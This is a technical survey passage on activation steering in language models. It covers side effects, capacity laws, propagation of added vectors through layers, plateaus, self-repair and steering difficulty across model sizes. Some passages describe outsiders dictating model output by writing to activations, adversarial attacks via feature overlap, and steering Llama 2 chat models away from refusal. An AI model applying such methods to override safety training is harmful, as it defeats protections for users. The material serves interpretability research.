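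The benchmark scored responses from 0 to 2 on whether they included the target concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Training α along with v, instead of choosing α afterwards, raised the average score from 0.66 to 0.74 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.80 to 0.92 in Qwen2.5-32B. Vectors trained with α fixed at 1 scored below 0.1 in both Gemma models.

Side effects remained severe in the larger models. Steering at every token cut accuracy on a small arithmetic test from 79% to 11% in Gemma 2 2B and from 97% to 7% in Qwen2.5-32B. When Bao and colleagues trained vectors to act on only four tokens of the prompt, accuracy was 51% in the Gemma model and 78% in the Qwen model. In these experiments, accuracy depended much more on which tokens the developer steered than on which model they used.

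### How much output one vector can dictate

The arithmetic for side effects treats v as unrelated to most other features. An outsider who can write to the activations can instead choose a vector for its exact effect on the output. Fort made the first measurements of how this kind of control grows with width, and summarised them in the law

t = κfa/n.

Here *t* is the length of the longest token sequence that the outsider can dictate exactly with a 50% chance of success. The outsider controls the activations of *a* input tokens and changes a fraction *f* of the coordinates in each. The same change may have to work in *n* different contexts, with a different target text for each, which divides *t* by *n*. The constant *κ* is the number of output tokens that the outsider can dictate by fully controlling one input token's activations, and Fort measured it separately for each model.

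Fort predicted κ by counting bits. If each coordinate has p bits, one token's activation holds dp bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. If fixing one bit of output takes χ bits of input, then

κ = dp / (χ log₂V).

For models with the same precision, vocabulary and χ, κ should therefore be proportional to width. In Pythia 70M, which has 512 coordinates of 16 bits each, κ would be about 525 if χ were 1. Fort measured a κ of 24, which implies that χ is about 22.

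The table gives Fort's results for the Pythia models, with layer counts added from the Pythia paper.

| Model | Layers | Width (d) | κ | d ÷ κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |

Most steps in this table change depth as well as width, but the 410M and 1.4B models are equally deep. The 1.4B model is twice as wide, and its κ is 128, compared with 70 for the 410M model, a factor of 1.83. An estimate from a smaller set of Fort's experiments puts the 1.4B model's κ at 119, a factor of 1.7. The wider model also has more parameters, and Fort used a version of the 410M model trained on data with duplicates removed, so width may not account for the whole difference.

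Fort also varied f within Pythia 1.4B, which kept depth, training and parameter count the same. Controlling only a half, a quarter or an eighth of the coordinates shortened the dictated text roughly in proportion. This is good evidence that control depends on how many coordinates the outsider can change, but it does not show that a wider model gives an outsider proportionally more control.

κ fell between Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B, although the width rose by a quarter. Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 both have 1.3 billion parameters and a width of 2,048, but Fort measured a κ of 43 for Phi-1 and 78 for Phi-1.5. Pythia 1.4B, which has the same width, has a κ of 128. Differences unrelated to width can therefore affect κ more than doubling the width does.

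The law also does not predict how large the added vectors must be, because it has no term for their magnitude. Fort's detailed experiments all changed the activations just after the embedding step, before the first layer. In Pythia 70M, placing up to 100 tokens between the altered activation and the target text did not visibly weaken the control. With 2,000 tokens in between, one activation could still control about eight target tokens.

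### Later tests of the law

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) studied almost the same thing as a form of compression. For each text, they trained one input vector to make a frozen model reproduce that text, and looked for the longest text the model could reproduce with 99% accuracy. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) trained two vectors and had the model produce the whole text in a single forward pass, so it could not use its own earlier output.

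The next table compares the three studies on random text, using κ from Fort and the longest reproduced text from the other two. The success criteria differ, so the values are best compared down each column.

| Model | Width | Fort's κ | One vector, token by token | Two vectors, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 65 | 90 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 | 90 |

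Kuratov and colleagues closely reproduced Fort's result for the pair with equal depth. Doubling the width increased the longest text the model could reproduce from 72 tokens to 139. They also found the same drop at Pythia 2.8B, which could reproduce only 128 tokens of text from books, versus 160 for the 1.4B model. Since the drop appeared in two different experiments, it probably reflects something about that model rather than measurement noise. They suggest that the larger Pythia models may have had too little training to make full use of their width.

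In the single-pass experiment, by contrast, doubling the width did not change the token limit. Mezentsev and Oseledets tested lengths about 40% apart, so a doubling of the limit would have shown, although they warn that training often stopped before it had converged. Perhaps the layers could not decode more than about 90 tokens at once, however much information the vectors held. In the Llama 3 family, the single-pass limit rose with model size, from 256 tokens to 362 and then 512, but those models differ in depth as well as width.

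Models of the same width also differed considerably in the compression experiments. Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1.4B both have a width of 2,048, but Llama could reproduce 316 tokens of random text from one vector, more than twice as many as Pythia. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), tested truncated versions of pretrained models and concluded that the frozen model that decodes the vector limits how much text the vector can carry. It also tracked how the vector changed as the text got longer. For each text, 30 to 100 directions accounted for 99% of this movement, in spaces with 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions.

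These results suggest that a model's width limits how much control a single added vector can give, and that the rest of the model determines how close an outsider can get to that limit.

### Overlap as a source of adversarial weakness

Most outsiders can't write to the residual stream, but they may be able to exploit feature overlap through the input. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a large error. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that many of these changes work by nudging many unrelated features that each overlap slightly with the target feature.

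Suppose that in a model of width d, m features each overlap with a target feature by about 1/√d, and that the input controls each of them separately, as in the toy models. Changing each feature by a small amount δ, with the sign that pushes the target up, raises the target's reading by mδ/√d. The input change has length δ√m, so the rise is √(m/d) times that length.

With 10,000 features and a width of 1,024, an input change of length 1 moves the target by 3.1, compared with 1 if the same length of change were made only to the target feature's own input. At a width of 4,096, the indirect effect falls to 1.6, but it returns to 3.1 if the wider model stores 40,000 features. As with the total side effect of steering, the number of features per dimension matters more than the width alone.

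Using toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis confirmed Elhage and colleagues' finding that vulnerability to attack rises with the number of features per dimension. The exception was a dip where the features formed opposite pairs, so the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount. Gorton and Lewis then trained networks on attacked inputs to make them more robust. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones, and their features overlapped about half as much on average.

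Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction of cause and effect in ResNet18, a real image classifier. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to reduce superposition directly and see whether the classifier became more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, changed the number of dimensions in a toy network that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the network had as many dimensions as classes. Accuracy under attack fell steadily as they added classes without adding dimensions.

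They then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a 12-layer model that sorts images into ten classes, and trained versions in which this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. Only the layer's width changed, so the comparison isolates its effect. As the width increased from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and ordinary accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

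In the narrowest version, the overlaps also predicted which unrelated classes an attack would make more or less likely. An attack meant to make the model classify a truck as a car, for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. This shows that attacks on the narrow versions exploited overlap, but it does not measure how much easier those versions were to attack.

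A model's features can also share fewer dimensions than its nominal width suggests. Stevinson and colleagues trained 384-dimensional classifiers with no added bottleneck, using increasingly strong weight decay. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, an ordinary training setting, could therefore undo the benefit of widening a model to reduce overlap.

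Both groups worked with toy networks and image classifiers, so the extent to which overlap contributes to attacks on language models remains unknown. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that overlap is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of weakness, so a model with little overlap could be vulnerable for other reasons.

### Many vectors with the same effect

When a steering vector works, researchers often treat it as the model's own direction for a concept. This is risky, because many different vectors can have nearly the same effect. For a small dose, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

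αJv,

where J is a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian. It records how much each output score changes when each coordinate of the residual stream changes. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, adding it to v makes no difference to the output at this level of approximation. If J has rank r, meaning that only r independent directions affect the scores, the vectors with no effect fill the other d − r dimensions. With r = 100, that would be 924 dimensions at a width of 1,024 and 3,996 at a width of 4,096.

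In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument to show that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering vector. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector changed how strongly the output showed the trait by only about an eighth of the ordinary spread in scores, on average.

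They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors that follow the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had an overlap of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the steered outputs had similar sentiment scores. The scores would also be similar if both vectors had little effect, so comparing the steered outputs only with each other doesn't show that either vector worked.

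The perpendicular directions also changed the model's predictions. In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added direction as long as the steering vector and measured how far the next-token scores moved. Depending on the model and trait, the perpendicular direction moved them anywhere from half as far as the original steering vector did to slightly farther. The trait could stay about the same while many other predictions changed, so two vectors with similar effects on the measured trait can have different side effects.

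It is also unclear how many directions have no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 of Qwen's 2,048 matter. But they counted the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts, and a model could still respond strongly to a direction in which its activations rarely vary. If each prompt supplied one activation, the count also could not have exceeded 200 at any width. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt too, so a vector that has no effect on the output for one prompt may have an effect for another.

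A vector that makes a model's output more formal may contain large components that have little to do with formality, so its success does not show that the model represents formality along that direction. Extra width makes this problem worse if the number of directions that matter grows more slowly than the width, d. Comparing Llama with Qwen can't show whether this happens, because the models also differ in depth and training. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest narrowing the choice of vector with further requirements, such as sparsity or independence between features, but they did not test whether these would recover a unique vector.

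A steered model may also be in a state it would never reach by itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, at any width, steered activations almost surely don't match those produced by any prompt. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost never produces one of those points.

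The proof rules out only an exact match, so a prompt could still lead to similar behaviour through different activations. Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations in three open models. They included long prompts filled with examples and found no close match. They conclude that steering a model past its refusals does not show that someone could do the same with a prompt alone.

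## How an added vector travels through the layers

After a developer adds a steering vector at layer 10 of a 36-layer model, each of the remaining 26 layers can leave it unchanged, enlarge it, rotate it or cancel part of it, and the developer has no direct control over which of these happens. The norm of the residual stream also usually grows from layer to layer, so the vector becomes a smaller share of the total.

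### A longer stream dilutes the dose

If h is the residual vector before a layer and f is the layer's contribution, the squared length afterwards is

|h + f|² = |h|² + 2(h · f) + |f|².

Suppose each layer's contribution is perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long. The middle term is then zero, and each layer multiplies the stream's length by √1.09, an increase of about 4%. The stream is 2.8 times its original length after 24 layers and 7.9 times after 48. Contributions that point partly in the stream's direction make it grow faster. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports roughly exponential growth across the models it examined.

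In this example, the stream starts at length 10, so a vector of length 1 added at the start makes up 10% of it. Even if no layer alters the vector, its share falls to 1.3% by the end because the stream grows. The same vector added after layer 48 would also make up only 1.3%. The share matters because most components rescale the stream before they use it.

Growth can also be uneven. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the first and last layers of Pythia 410M changed the stream's length a lot, while the middle layers changed it little. A developer who wants an added vector to have the same length relative to the stream at two layers therefore has to measure the stream's typical length at each. Designers can also change how strongly each layer acts on the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*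 (2026) describes layers with a learned gain that sets how far they rotate the stream. The average gain stayed nearly constant from the first layer to the last.

How much of the vector's effect survives depends on more than dilution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that rescaling shrinks a disturbance of fixed size more when the stream vector is longer, but that the weight matrices after it can enlarge the disturbance again. These factors multiply over many layers, and none is guaranteed to stay below one, so we have to measure whether the disturbance grows or fades.

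### A linear model of depth

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, made such measurements in three GPT-2 models. They borrowed a method from control engineering that describes a system by a state that changes over time. They treated the last token's residual vector as the state and each layer as one time step.

They first ran a prompt normally and recorded the activations. They then held all the other tokens' activations fixed, so that each layer became a function of the last token's vector alone. For small changes, such a function behaves like multiplication by the layer's Jacobian. If δₖ is the change in the stream before layer k, the change after it is approximately

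δₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖ(δₖ + uₖvₖ),

where Aₖ is the Jacobian, vₖ is a steering vector of length 1 and uₖ is the dose. Nettasinghe and Joseph computed a separate difference-of-means vector for each layer. If Aₖ left every vector unchanged, the added vector would simply stay in the stream. In general, the matrix can stretch, shrink or rotate it.

The largest of the three models has a width of 1,280, so each Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries. Nettasinghe and Joseph replaced the 1,280 dimensions with 32 directions at each layer, one of which is the steering vector. To find the other 31, they multiplied steering vectors by the Jacobians, averaged over a set of prompts, and kept the resulting directions. Each layer's matrix then has 32 × 32, or 1,024, entries. Choosing the other 31 directions at random gave worse predictions, which suggests that an added vector spreads into a small number of particular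 directions as it travels.

The reduced matrices predict how much a dose at any one layer will change the final result. The predicted gain at layer k is

gₖ ≈ v_L · (A_L₋₁ ⋯ Aₖ₊₁ Aₖ vₖ).

To calculate the gain, we multiply the steering vector by the matrix of each layer it passes through, then measure how far the result points along the concept's direction at the end of the network. With a gain of 2, a dose of 0.1 raises the final reading by 0.2.

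To test the predictions, Nettasinghe and Joseph added and subtracted 0.1 times the vector at each layer of the full model, using new prompts. They did this for ten two-way classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured gains.

| Model | Layers | Width | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
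| GPT-2 small (117M) | 12 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 medium (345M) | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 large (762M) | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2 large, 32 directions were enough to predict nearly the whole pattern of gains. In some tasks, gain rose almost steadily towards the last layers, while in others it was high across a broad band of middle and late layers.

Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that extra width might make the Jacobians more stable, but width, depth and parameter count all rise together in the table, so the table can't isolate the cause. Small ordering errors also lower the rank correlation less when there are more layers. Swapping two neighbouring layers in a perfect ranking lowers it by 0.007 in a 12-layer model but by only 0.0003 in a 36-layer one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary correlation, which doesn't use ranks, rose too.

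The results also come from a single model family, introduced in 2019, and from a narrow kind of steering. Because the other tokens stay fixed, the reduced model leaves out any effect that spreads through them. The final reading is a projection inside the network, so predicting it well does not guarantee predicting the text well. The dose was also small. If coordinates have a typical size of 1, an activation in GPT-2 large is about 36 long, and a dose of 0.1 is less than 0.3% of that. In a separate check, the predictions stayed accurate for doses from 0.01 to 0.5, but developers often add much longer vectors.

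### Spreading the dose over several layers

If the model responds linearly, the predicted gains also show how to divide a dose among layers. Let h now stand for the list of gains, one per layer, and u for the list of doses. The change in the final reading is h · u. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy of a schedule as the sum of its squared doses, |u|². To reach a target change Δy with the least energy, a developer should use

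u = Δy · h / |h|².

Each layer gets a dose proportional to its gain. Suppose three layers have gains of 1, 2 and 2, and the target is 0.9. Then |h|², the sum of the squared gains, is 9, and the doses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The energy, which is the sum of the squared doses, is 0.09. If every layer got the same dose, each dose would have to be 0.18, and the energy would be 0.097. If only the last layer got a dose, it would have to be 0.45, and the energy would be 0.20.

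In GPT-2 large, this schedule used the least energy, or tied for the least, in every task and for every target. Equal doses at all layers often took two to five times as much energy. Steering only at the last layer often took about ten times as much, and steering only at a badly chosen early layer could take hundreds of times as much. Nettasinghe and Joseph measured this in the full model by increasing each schedule's strength until the reading reached the target.

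Much of the reduction in energy compared with single-layer steering comes from the fact that energy is calculated by squaring the doses. If all 36 layers had the same gain, a developer could replace a dose of 1 at one layer with a dose of 1/36 at each, and the energy would fall 36-fold with the same total dose and result. Spreading the dose may still be worthwhile, because many small additions are less likely to push any one layer far from its normal operation. The comparison with equal doses is more informative because both schedules spread the dose over every layer.

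Energy also doesn't account for the growth of the residual stream. A vector of length 1 has the same energy at the first layer, where it may be a large share of the activation, as near the end, where it may be a tiny share. Energy doesn't measure side effects either, so the schedule with the lowest energy doesn't necessarily have the fewest side effects.

### Stable regions and sudden changes

In experiments with larger changes, lengthening the added vector often has almost no effect at first and then an abrupt one. A linear model would predict that doubling the vector's length doubles the effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) called the ranges with almost no effect "activation plateaus" in their interim research report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*.

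Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied them by blending the activations of two prompts. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". They took the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, A and B, and replaced A with

A + α(B − A),

where α ran from 0 to 1 in 50 values. For each blend they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, it barely moved at first, then jumped from near the result for one prompt to near the result for the other, then flattened out again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

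Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, where small changes make little difference to the output, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region. They found no such regions in an untrained model. The boundaries between regions became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. The results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

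The comparison across sizes included Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which both have 28 layers but have widths of 1,536 and 3,584. If the larger model has sharper boundaries, as the general trend suggests, extra layers can't be the cause. The models also differ in parameter count and number of heads, so the pair doesn't isolate the effect of width.

In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) varied the number of layers between the change and the measurement in GPT-2 large. Plateaus became flatter and boundaries sharper with each additional layer. Because width and training stayed fixed, this comparison isolates the effect of the distance the change travels, but it doesn't compare models of different depths. The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the feed-forward blocks' outputs constant across the blends, while holding the attention heads'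 outputs constant made little difference.

Small effects in each layer can add up to a plateau. For example, suppose a blend lies a fraction t of the way from A to B, and each layer moves it to 3t² − 2t³. Blends at 0, 0.5 and 1 stay where they are, and all others move towards the nearer end. A blend at 0.40 moves to 0.35 after one layer and 0.03 after five. Two blends close to the midpoint, one on each side, end up about 1.5 times as far apart after one layer and 7.6 times as far after five.

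The linear predictions were also almost perfect in GPT-2 large. The findings are compatible because Nettasinghe and Joseph made tiny changes, while the blending experiments moved the activation all the way from one prompt's value to another's. A linear model can describe the slight slope of a plateau without predicting where the plateau ends. A least-energy schedule computed from tiny doses could therefore give the wrong dose for changing the model's behaviour.

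Subramani's restaurant reviews are consistent with stable regions, since adding a small amount of the vector changed nothing and adding more reversed the sentiment. They aren't strong evidence for such regions, though, because choosing a single word from smoothly changing probabilities can also change the text suddenly.

### Do concept directions leave a plateau sooner?

Plateaus may be a sign of error correction, in which layers remove the noise from overlapping features. If so, a vector added along a real feature should escape the plateau more easily than one added in a direction that mixes features.

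Heimersheim and Mendel found in 2024 that pushes towards other real activations affected GPT-2 more than random pushes did, but Heimersheim later became less confident in that result because of a possible problem with the baseline. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) instead used difference-of-means vectors for concepts such as wealth and gender, and compared pushes along one concept with pushes along a mixture of two.

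They rotated an early activation towards each direction without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the late activations had changed by a set amount. If x and y are the pushes along two concepts, each divided by the push needed when using that concept alone, the points where the plateau ends should lie on the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

When p is 2, the curve is a circle and only the total length of the push matters. If p is greater than 2, a push that mixes concepts has to be longer than a push along a single concept. In Gemma 2 9B, p averaged 2.42 for concept vectors, 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and 2.03 for random directions. Results for concept vectors were similar in five other models.

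The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two concepts must be about 6% longer than a push along one concept to leave the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their vectors only approximate the model's true features, which would make the measured p too low. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the pushes away from those features.

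They also acknowledge that plateaus may not come from error correction. A model might instead have learned to return unusual activations to its normal range, whichever features they contain. Either process would weaken small steering vectors, but error correction by feature would weaken a vector less if it pointed along a feature.

### Layers that cancel or transform earlier changes

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence of cancellation in their paper *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They measured the angle between the vectors that neighbouring layers added to the stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine was about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, this means the later layer removes about a fifth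 of what the earlier one wrote.

Scaling the earlier layer's contribution up and down tested whether the next layer was responding to it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the next layer often wrote something in the same direction, partly replacing it.

They then used the next layer's Jacobian to see which parts of an earlier layer's contribution it cancelled. If a change of size 1 in some direction makes the layer write λ in that direction, the stream ends up with 1 + λ. λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 among the strongest components of the earlier contribution. A component with λ = −1 disappears after one layer, while one with λ = 0.5 grows by half. Two steering vectors of equal length, added at the same point, could therefore have very different effects one layer later.

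Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer does not cancel, but they did not test this. They also suggest that cancellation may be why some steering has to be very strong to work. The cancellation began to weaken when they amplified a layer's contribution to more than twice its normal size.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this cancellation. All the evidence for the 32-direction linear model comes from GPT-2, so it may not work as well in model families whose layers correct each other. However, cancellation can be linear, in which case a linear model could in principle include it.

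An added vector can also disappear from its original direction while keeping its influence. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) followed added vectors through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At each later layer, they took the difference between the residual stream with and without the vector, and projected it onto the vector. The projection shrank roughly exponentially over the layers.

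In another test, they added a vector at layer 2 to the tokens of one of five sentences, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. In layer 3, every attention head shifted its attention most strongly towards the altered sentence. They then read the model's answer at later layers by applying its output matrix to the final token's stream. The answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. Over these layers, the original vector faded while information about its location built up at a different token, so tracking only the original direction would have missed this information.

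The side effects also varied by layer. When Hahami and colleagues added vectors at layer 0, the model became more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions whose correct answer was "no". When they added vectors of the same length at layer 8 or later, it became slightly less likely to do so. They computed a new vector for each layer, so the layer may not be the only cause of this difference.

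### Why many layers do similar work

Each layer of a deep model could build on a result that only the previous layer can supply, in which case changing one layer would disrupt all the later ones. But if many layers do similar work, changing one may barely affect the model.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of each arrangement by measuring how far each layer rotates the stream. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90 degrees, and most middle layers by around 26 degrees. This held for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotated the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so the extra layers did not simply add new stages after the existing ones.

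They also fitted a formula to 203 training results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

loss ≈ a/d^0.98 + b/L^1.2 + c/D^0.30 + a constant.

Here D is the number of training tokens. The width term matches the inverse-width law that three of the same researchers reported earlier. The depth exponent has a standard error of 0.3, so it is consistent with 1, which would mean that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss due to limited depth. Width and depth tend to increase together in the Chinchilla models, so the formula separates their effects statistically rather than through a controlled comparison.

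Liu and colleagues explain the inverse-depth law as a result of averaging. If each of L layers estimates the same correction with an independent error of variance σ², the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/L. When the errors are small, the loss is roughly proportional to this variance, so it falls as 1/L.

Another possible explanation is that the layers follow a smooth path, and more layers allow smaller steps along it. To compare the two explanations, Liu and colleagues trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. All the networks had the same width, so this experiment does isolate depth. When the 128-layer network followed a smooth path, the loss of the smaller ones eventually fell as about 1/L³. When its layers had unrelated weights, the loss fell as about 1/L, as in the language models. Neighbouring layers in the language models also tended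 to write in nearly unrelated directions, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path. Liu and colleagues concede that some other process could produce the same pattern.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, showed how attention could lead to this kind of averaging. Their small models had to find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. Each layer looked at the same examples, and the model averaged the layers' answers. If eᵢ is the error of layer i, the squared error of the average is

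(1/L²)(Σᵢ eᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ eᵢeⱼ).

Let A be the mean of eᵢ² and C the mean of eᵢeⱼ over pairs of different layers. There are L terms in the first sum and L(L − 1) in the second, so the expected loss is

C + (A − C)/L.

C is the error that the layers share, which extra depth cannot remove. A − C comes from differences between the layers' errors, and averaging divides it by L. In the trained models, both C and A − C became nearly constant as depth increased, so the reducible part of the loss fell as 1/L.

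This depended on the softmax, which lets a layer concentrate its attention on the most relevant examples. Models with linear attention couldn't do this and stopped improving after one or two layers. The formula is exact only because the layers work in parallel on fixed inputs. Peng and colleagues saw similar scaling when they let the layers change those inputs, but they did not show that full language models work this way.

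Liu and colleagues also cite other researchers' evidence of redundancy, including experiments in which models kept working after layers were deleted or reordered. They cite *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) as evidence that language models don't use depth to exploit the compositional structure of data, in which complex parts are built from simpler ones.

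Despite this redundancy, not all layers are interchangeable. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted its representation of the landmark's name. They then restored one activation at a time from an uncorrupted run and checked whether the model again predicted "Seattle". The activations that helped fell into two groups. The earlier group seemed to retrieve information about the landmark, and the later group seemed to extract the city from it. Layers within each group may do similar work.

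### Self-repair when a component is missing

Some layers also compensate when an earlier layer is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this for attention layers in language models, including models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it might be expected to teach such compensation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution. Later components made up for part of the lost effect, but the amount varied widely between prompts. Sometimes they overcorrected, leaving the effect larger than before.

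Some of this repair requires no backup component. If removing a head reduces the stream's length from 100 to 95, the rescaling before the output scores makes everything that remains about 5% larger. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's effect and cancel less of it when the head is missing.

These experiments removed something from the model, whereas steering usually adds something, so later layers could compensate for a missing head without opposing an added vector. Patrawala and colleagues' experiments link the two effects: the same neighbouring layers opposed an enlarged contribution and partly replaced a missing one. A steered model can also correct itself later, while it is writing. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies this as a separate form of resistance.

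### Is a deeper model harder to change at one layer?

If layers contribute equally to an average, removing one takes away about 4% of the total in a 24-layer model and about 2% in a 48-layer model. Self-repair may reduce the effect further. By this reasoning, editing the weights of a single layer should become less effective as depth increases. Liu and colleagues point to Meng and colleagues (2022), who changed facts stored in a model more successfully by editing a group of layers than by editing one.

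Every later layer can read a steering vector, and the developer can make it much longer than any single layer's contribution. If each layer in a deeper model rotates the residual stream less, a vector of the same length relative to the stream could have a larger effect. Suppose a middle layer rotates the stream by 26 degrees in a 24-layer model and by 13 degrees in a 48-layer one. A vector equal to 10% of the stream's length would then be about 22% of the size of one layer's change in the shallower model and 44% in the deeper one.

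A deeper model removes more of an added vector unless each of its layers removes proportionally less. If each layer in a 24-layer model removes 5% of whatever remains of the vector, about 29% survives all 24 layers. If each layer of a 48-layer model also removed 5%, only about 9% would survive. But if doubling the depth halved the share each layer removes to 2.5%, about 30% would survive, almost the same as in the shallower model.

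The shrinking rotations in deeper Pythia models make the second case plausible, but they measure what each layer normally does, not how it responds to an added vector. The plateau experiments show that a change meets more resistance as it passes through more layers of GPT-2 large, but not whether a 48-layer model resists more than a 24-layer one. To find out, researchers would need to train models that differ only in depth, add vectors of the same relative length at the same fraction of the way through, and measure the dose at which behaviour changes.

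## Whether larger models are easier or harder to steer

Some studies that compared steering in small and large models found the larger models harder to steer, and others found them easier. One study that made the steering strengths comparable across models found no clear trend. Because width and depth usually grow together, these studies mainly compare overall size.

### Studies that found larger models harder to steer

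Ali and colleagues steered the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They added a refusal vector at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded how much the answers to multiple-choice questions changed. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model. The peak effect shrank as the models got larger, and Ali and colleagues fitted it with the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

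where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B.

Three measurements can't test this curve, because it has three adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through any three points that fall and then level off. It also can't hold for models below about 2.3 billion parameters, where it gives a change in probability above 1, which is impossible.

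Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it, but their results don't fit this guess well. If steering happens 40% of the way through, about 19 layers remain in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. Nearly all of the drop in the vector's effect came between 7B and 13B, a difference of only five remaining layers. Doubling the remaining layers from 24 to 48 made little further difference. This comparison also can't separate the effects of depth and width, because both are 25% larger in the 13B model than in the 7B model.

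Steering strength is another possible cause. Ali and colleagues set the length of each vector to the average length of the differences between refusing and complying activations, rather than to a fixed share of the activation's length, so the relative strength may have varied between models.

The three models may also have differed in how firmly they refused harmful requests before steering. If so, they had different amounts of room to change, and the same steering could have affected each one differently. Developers use human ratings of chat models' answers to train them to refuse such requests, and Ali and colleagues think this training is why steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it.

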